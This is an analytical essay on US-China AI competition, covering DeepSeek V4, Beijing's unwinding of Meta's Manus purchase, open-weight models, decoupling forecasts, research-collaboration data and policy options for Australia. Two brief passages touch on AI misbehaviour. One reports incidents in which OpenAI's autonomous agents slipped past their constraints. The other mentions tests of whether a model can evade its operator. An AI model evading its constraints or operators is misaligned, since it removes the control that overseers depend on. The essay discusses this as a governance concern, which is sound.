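V4's design may help Chinese chips in another way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, the model handles very long documents much more efficiently because it uses new methods to compress its record of earlier text. A smaller record takes up less high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei has struggled to obtain.

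### Beijing undoes the sale of Manus

Three days after V4 came out, Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks. A Chinese disputes lawyer traces Manus's history in an analysis for the legal publisher Chambers. Engineers at a Beijing company called Butterfly Effect built the early version, and a Singapore company of the same name appeared around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and then raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

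An American company was buying a Singaporean one, so Beijing needed grounds to intervene. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Under rules in force since 2021, officials can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of a business in a sensitive field, including "key technologies". Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that reviewers look at where the technology, staff and data came from, regardless of where the holding company is based. If officials prohibit a completed deal, the parties must undo it and cannot appeal.

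The NDRC announced the prohibition on 27 April and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Its one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the transaction had complied fully with the law. Zhang calls the acquisition "proposed", but Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta. Beijing was apparently reversing a completed sale, a stronger step than blocking a proposed one.

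Zhang also says more about the legal reasoning than Beijing has. Zhang writes that officials concluded that Manus's abilities, especially in "semantic recognition", fell into key-technology categories that need approval before transfer abroad. The NDRC has published no such finding. The Commerce Ministry did say in January that it would assess the deal against the rules on technology exports and data transfers, but Chambers treats only the investment security review as confirmed. The most relevant entry in China's export catalogue covers only certain language technologies designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Zhou also thinks technology transfer was a serious concern, so Zhang may well be right about the motive.

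Zhang reads the decision as a message to Chinese founders that "the era of freely arbitraging between Chinese talent and US capital is ending." She and Zhou both suggest that moving to Singapore may no longer protect them. In comments reproduced in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University saw the decision as a signal against the loss of talent, data and capital. During the review, officials reportedly advised two Manus executives not to leave China. The law firm Withers says China's securities regulator has also been pressing companies not to list in Hong Kong through offshore holding companies.

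The NDRC denies part of this. Its spokesman, Li Chao, said it had never required technology firms to refuse foreign investment, Iris Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. Both statements can be true if founders may still take foreign money but may not sell control. Washington has also restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI systems, through Treasury rules in effect since January 2025.

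Later events fit Zhang's reading. Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and its founders took charge again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reported that the company would delete some of the data users had generated since the sale to Meta.

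### Is China open and America closed?

Zhang uses these events to draw a broader contrast with the American model of AI, which she describes as proprietary, vertically integrated, expensive, and reliant on Nvidia chips and giant cloud companies. She describes the Chinese model as open, cheap, aimed at industry and closely aligned with state policy.

The contrast between open and closed is broadly right for the leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI let people download theirs. Zhang uses the term "open source" loosely, because the strict definition also requires the training code and data. Kotasthane and colleagues note that the American companies Meta, Google and Nvidia also release open-weight models, but judge that these models trail the Chinese ones in coding, agent tasks and general ability.

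Vertical integration distinguishes the countries less clearly. Alibaba runs its own cloud, trains its own models and sells applications, which is why its chairman, Joe Tsai, puts it in the same class as Google.

The word "cheap" also needs qualifying. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million to train a frontier open-weight model in 2026. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the AI company 01.AI, says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones. Provincial governments cover some of this spending by offering vouchers worth 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing cost.

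American laboratories may also be paying for part of it. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the work of learning how to produce them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. In July 2026 the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. K3 has sometimes identified itself as Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. These accusations do not show how much either company gained. If the gain was large, the low-cost Chinese approach depends on the expensive American one, and Zhang's two systems are less separate than they appear.

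The government took up openness as policy only after DeepSeek's success. Interconnects says companies had probably chosen it earlier to catch up and win users quickly, when AI was still a fringe issue for Beijing. In March 2024, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with the leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, but that laggards might do so. Moonshot later opened its own models. Yang then said that this did not improve the underlying model but did help find customers who would build on it.

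That weakens Sun and Zhang's claim about pooled expertise, at least for the company that releases a model. The industry as a whole does gain, because Chinese laboratories build on one another's published models. Alibaba gains cloud revenue, which grew 34 per cent in a year, partly because developers run its free models on its paid servers. Alex He reports in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that Liang Wenfeng sees little risk in openness, since running a frontier model cheaply is hard even for someone who has the weights.

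Kotasthane and colleagues reject some analysts' argument that Chinese companies give models away because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese company and releases the most, while smaller firms with fewer chips have often tried to keep their models closed.

In the second half of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3, among the strongest Chinese models when it came out in July, lagged behind the leading American models. Kotasthane and colleagues estimated the gap at roughly six months, and Lee at six to nine. Zhang fairly describes the assumption of a substantial and durable American lead as "under strain", though the lead remains.

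If it does disappear, the reasons for openness may disappear too. The *Financial Times* reported in July that regulators led by the Commerce Ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about whether foreigners should still be allowed to download Chinese model weights. Alex He sees the Manus decision as part of the same effort to protect Chinese technology, and expects companies to guard their models more closely as they get nearer to leading the field. Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that Beijing will impose a sudden ban, which would drive developers to other suppliers and make Alibaba lose cloud customers. They expect gradual limits from about late 2028, such as holding back the downloadable version of a new model for six months while foreigners pay to use it online.

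## Rival technology blocs and Australia's choices

A Chinese limit on model downloads would add to the barriers created by US chip restrictions. Zhang treats both governments' restrictions as part of decoupling, the separation of two countries' supply chains, research, investment and technical standards. Between September 2024 and May 2026, she made three forecasts of how far decoupling would go. They differ most on what choices would remain for countries like Australia, which depends on the United States for security and on China for trade.

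### Three forecasts in twenty months

Zhang (2024) began her first forecast of rival technology blocs with IBM's retreat from China. She wrote that a "Silicon Curtain" could split the world's technology into one sphere led by the United States and its allies and another led by China. She traced the trend back to 2010, when Google withdrew its search service from the mainland, and explained it mainly as a clash between an American belief in an open internet and the rule of law and Chinese state control. IBM's retreat is weak evidence for that explanation, because Zhang also writes that Chinese cloud and AI companies had eroded IBM's competitive edge. A company that loses customers to better local rivals would shrink even if the two governments were on good terms.

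By May 2025 Zhang was more certain. In the article UTS posted that month, she argued that the rivalry had moved from containment, in which Washington tries to hold China back, to the formation of blocs. Three events persuaded her: American executives told senators that their lead over China had narrowed to months, Washington warned companies off Huawei's Ascend chips, and Trump agreed to ship advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which promised to build data centres to American standards.

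Zhang thought the United States and its allies might gain at first. In the medium term she saw two systems emerging, one built around Nvidia, the chip designer ARM and Western data rules, and the other around Ascend chips and alternatives such as RISC-V. She wrote that "non-alignment is becoming untenable" and that technology alliances might come to resemble defence pacts in the long run.

A year later, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Zhang judged full decoupling unlikely. China still needed foreign lithography machines, and the United States could not cut itself off from Chinese supply chains, markets and factories. But she expected the two systems to drift apart. On 30 April the US Federal Communications Commission had tightened its restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Zhang warned that companies might eventually have to comply with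 two sets of technical standards and build for two kinds of software.

All three forecasts describe growing separation, and the last adds a limit to it. They conflict over third countries such as Australia. If non-alignment is untenable, Australia has to pick a bloc, but in the 2026 article it may have to operate in both. That would be costly, though it is a kind of non-alignment.

Saudi Arabia's behaviour supports the later view. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank partly funded by the Defence Department, ranks countries by how intensively their scientists work with China's. Its paper *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that Saudi Arabia rose from 46th place in 2005 to eighth in 2024. Saudi Arabia has since agreed to take American chips as well. RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, also fits awkwardly into a Chinese bloc because it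 began at the University of California, Berkeley, and anyone may use it.

### Chips against rare earths

Zhang explains the drift with "weaponised interdependence", a term the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in 2019. They observed that global networks for money, data and goods tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Washington cuts others off when it forbids chip sales. Beijing can do something similar with rare earths because China controls much of the world's capacity to process them. Zhang calls these metals indispensable for advanced manufacturing, defence systems and clean energy.

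Zhang sees a paradox in how the United States and China each lose some of their power by using it. Chinese buyers turn to Huawei when Washington withholds chips, so the next American threat worries them less. When Beijing withholds rare earths, it gives other governments more reason to pay for their own processing plants.

The paradox concerns incentives, but a country with every incentive to replace a product may still need years to do it. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, heard repeatedly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. He cites congressional projections in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that China will make a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after the H200 went on sale. If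 leadership in AI is decided in the next few years, that delay could be worth more to Washington than the leverage it loses afterwards, but the lost leverage would matter more in a contest that lasts for decades.

Some of that leverage would have disappeared anyway, because Beijing had already set targets for domestic chipmaking tools. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, through partners outside China. This leak shortens the delay, but it also weakens the companies' incentive to switch to Huawei chips.

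Washington still has something to offer some Chinese companies, judging by the requests Graylin heard in Shanghai. Chinese contacts asked most often for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their own designations. Nobody asked on behalf of Huawei, which has accepted its listing as permanent. Huawei therefore has no reason to make concessions in return for relief, so the paradox is probably complete for Huawei but not for Alibaba. Zhang suggested that Trump might use Nvidia's chips as leverage, but Beijing had already blocked purchases of the H200, which weakens that leverage.

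Rare earths may be a less durable source of leverage than chips. Chip designers release better chips every year or two, so a Chinese factory that matches today's best chip will be behind again by the time it opens. A company outside China that learns to separate neodymium won't fall behind in this way. It needs money, permits and customers willing to pay more than the Chinese price, and repeated threats from Beijing make those customers easier to find.

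### What 1.4 million papers show

Zhang's most systematic evidence on decoupling comes from a study of AI research. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a large index of academic work, and published the results in *Science and Public Policy*. They used bibliometrics to count publications and their authors, and social network analysis to map a network in which two countries are linked when their researchers write a paper together.

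They divide the period into four phases. From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with a single centre. China's rise from 2010 to 2016 added a second centre. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, even as relations between the governments worsened, and from 2022 to 2025 they see "strategic bifurcation". The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) adds Zhang's finding that the partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019. She told its reporter that one cluster was forming around China and another around the United States.

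Zhang and colleagues call the result "asymmetric centrality". China publishes the most, while the United States keeps more structural influence. Centrality measures how important a country is to the network. A country can be central because it has many links, or because it connects countries that rarely work with each other, so that ideas pass between them through its universities. Publishing more papers does little to create the second kind of centrality.

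China and the United States have collaborated extensively on AI research, though the partnership is now under strain. *Artificial intelligence publication output and international collaboration*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, counts 274,096 AI articles from China and 133,601 from the United States over 2003 to 2022. The two countries produced 13,631 articles together, about a tenth of the American total and a twentieth of the Chinese one. Britain and Germany, the most prolific pair that included neither country, produced 2,166.

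Patent data also support part of the asymmetry. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the two countries were converging in the scale and direction of their AI inventions, but that Chinese patents relied heavily on American technology while American patents relied much less on Chinese technology. American influence may still be slipping. In *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, Ellis (2025) describes an analysis by the company Digital Science that puts China ahead in both research volume and citation attention. The analysis also names China as the strongest AI research collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union, so "bifurcation" describes the trend better than the current situation.

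ASPI found the same 2019 peak in more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because ASPI's data also come from the Web of Science. Its method does add something. A raw count of joint papers can rise merely because everyone is publishing more, so ASPI calculates collaboration intensity:

I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R_A × R_B)

Here C is the weighted number of papers that countries A and B wrote together, and R_A and R_B are their total research outputs. If both countries published five times as much but wrote the same number of joint papers, intensity would fall to a fifth. On this measure, US–China collaboration is moving back towards its 2005 level. The share of China's international collaborations that involved American scientists fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter by 2025.

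Why it fell is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues conclude that political intervention increasingly shapes who works with whom, and ASPI points out that the downturn coincided with the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that mainly prosecuted academics. But publication records cannot show what would have happened without the programme, and there are other possible explanations. The pandemic stopped travel in 2020, and Chinese scientists had more good colleagues at home. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compared the actual links between countries with randomised networks and found that the United States and China had been diverging for a long time, which suggests that recent policy sped up the divergence rather than starting it.

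British collaboration with China only levelled off, even though spending on joint projects by Britain's national research funder fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. A better test of whether restrictions reduce collaboration would compare scientists affected by a restriction with similar scientists who were not, before and after it began.

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published rules that appeared to bar any institution under US sanctions, including Chinese AI companies. They apologised and reversed the rules four days later, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The China Association for Science and Technology nevertheless stood by its decision not to count papers at the 2026 conference, which Sydney was due to host in December, as achievements when it assessed scientists. One former NeurIPS area chair told The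 Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers, for fear that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. The episode gave Chinese institutions a reason to build up their own conferences.

### Talks, rules and AI safety

Zhang has written little about what global AI rules should contain. The IBM article ends with a one-sentence call for both countries to build new frameworks for governing technology, including data security and ethical standards for AI.

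Zhang's 2024 review of George Takach's *Cold War 2.0* criticises his account of a contest between democracies and autocracies in which AI is the central battlefield. She objects that he overlooks how much the two sides' economies depend on each other, and therefore what decoupling would cost. She also faults him for neglecting China's dominance in processing critical minerals. Takach does warn about AI taking command of weapons, but Zhang wanted more on unintended consequences in combat and on how to govern AI in countries with nuclear weapons. She proposes no rules herself and does not estimate the cost of decoupling.

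*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Zhang and Yuejin Du, October 2026) addresses AI safety directly, starting from incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous agents slipped past their constraints. It describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its edge, and each government fears the same about its country. Zhang and Du therefore propose a narrower goal than a slowdown, which is to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. They argue that Washington can benefit from this without trusting China or sharing its best models.

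Zhang and Du point out that whoever reports a failure bears the burden and may show attackers where to strike, while everyone else benefits. This is a difficulty for their proposal, because it repeats the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Graylin describes one possible way round it: a shared vocabulary for incidents with agreed thresholds for reporting them, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow, which the two navies found useful even though they remained adversaries. He also found Chinese regulators much more concerned with controlling information than with humans losing control of AI, and thought that cooperation against malicious use in cyber, biological and chemical fields had better prospects. Zhang and Du's focus on cyber incidents suits that kind of cooperation.

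The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in July that the two countries also share ways to test whether a model can devise new pathogens or evade its operator. Some of these methods could also help a rival build the dangerous abilities they test for. Carnegie's rule of thumb is that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

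Zhang had hoped that the Beijing summit of May 2026 would keep the rivalry from hardening into a lasting rupture. It is hard to tell what the summit contributed on AI. The clearest movement came in September, when officials from the two countries were due to hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank. It is unclear whether the leaders had agreed on the dialogue in May. By September, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported. That meeting, in Washington, ended on 25 September with a two-month extension of the trade truce, according to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026). In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) took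 much the same view as Zhang and Du, that neither country was ready to slow down but the two had plenty to discuss.

China has meanwhile been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. No Western country signed, and He expects a China-centred coalition that resists Western technology controls. Graylin thinks that Beijing intends to compete with the United Nations' AI process, but that WAICO's programme of training and computing access overlaps with UN plans and could work alongside them. WAICO is quite different from the joint framework Zhang wanted. Indonesia, which she called a swing state in 2025, is a founding member, but signing up for training does not oblige it to give up American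 technology.

### Advice to Canberra

Zhang complained that Takach offered Australia no concrete advice, and dismissed his suggestion of working through coalitions of democracies as "an old cliche". She instead proposed that Australia pursue an independent foreign policy, work with both powers on science, and take part in international partnerships, especially those that set technical standards. Writing about DeepSeek in January 2025, Sun and Zhang added that Australia should choose research partners mainly for their excellence and invest in its own AI infrastructure and talent.

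Zhang's advice became more specific in 2026. In February, Zhang (2026) recommended that Australia diversify its suppliers of robot parts, make more of the key ones at home, and back specialised robots for mining, farming, aged care and remote operations. In August, in *Physical AI is next* (2026), she argued that Australia could do well without entering the humanoid robot race between China and America, and could instead become a place to test such machines. Her argument rested partly on safety, because a faulty machine in a mine or hospital can injure people, whereas a faulty software agent damages computer systems. She thought talk of AI "going rogue" might hide a more ordinary failing, human hubris, because capabilities can advance faster than safeguards.

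ASPI makes the security case in *As China's AI industry grows, Australia must support its own* (2025). It argues that Chinese commercial breakthroughs routinely end up in security and surveillance work under a policy called military-civil fusion. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, but ASPI thinks such bans come too late once Chinese technology is embedded in cloud services, universities and supply chains. It wants the government to audit where AI systems come from and who maintains them, develop secure alternatives with trusted allies, and set clearer rules for risky research partnerships.

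The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want investment at home, less dependence on foreign suppliers and an Australian voice in standards. Buying from allies does not end that dependence. The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* warns that Australia could supply the land, power and water for foreign data centres while foreign companies still decide price and access. The government has moved towards this shared agenda, with a new Office of AI and mandatory national standards due before parliament in early 2027, according to *Prime Minister Albanese*, a summary by ARM Hub, an Australian robotics and manufacturing body.

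Their main disagreement is about research. Excellence alone is a weak rule for choosing partners, because a Chinese university with military ties may also be excellent. ASPI reported in 2018 that Australian universities were working with the Chinese military, often through institutions that appeared civilian and sometimes with Australian government grants. Zhang's advice doesn't address that case. Screening has since coincided with, and may have caused, a fall of almost two-thirds in Australian Research Council funding for projects with China-based collaborators, from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024.

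Screening can also go too far. In August 2026 Foreign Minister Penny Wong cancelled a joint college between the Australian National University and Shandong University on national security grounds. Sun (2026), in *If the US can't afford to keep China out, can Australia?*, reports that Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate and former head of the Australian university, objected that the college did no research and posed "almost no risk". Its undergraduates studied in China for three years before moving to Canberra. The government may have had unpublished information, but on the known facts the decision is hard to reconcile with ASPI's own advice that risk management should help researchers make informed choices, not punish them.

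Zhang and colleagues end their study by urging support for "bridge" nations that keep the two research clusters in contact. This role would suit Australia, but it would worry security officials because shared knowledge can reach military laboratories. ASPI, for its part, warns that restrictions could isolate allied countries from new centres of innovation. The sensible course is probably to screen each project, with strict limits on work that has military uses and few limits on undergraduate teaching or research that its authors will publish anyway. Australia would then have more Chinese partners than ASPI's emphasis on trusted allies implies, but fewer than Zhang's test of excellence would allow.
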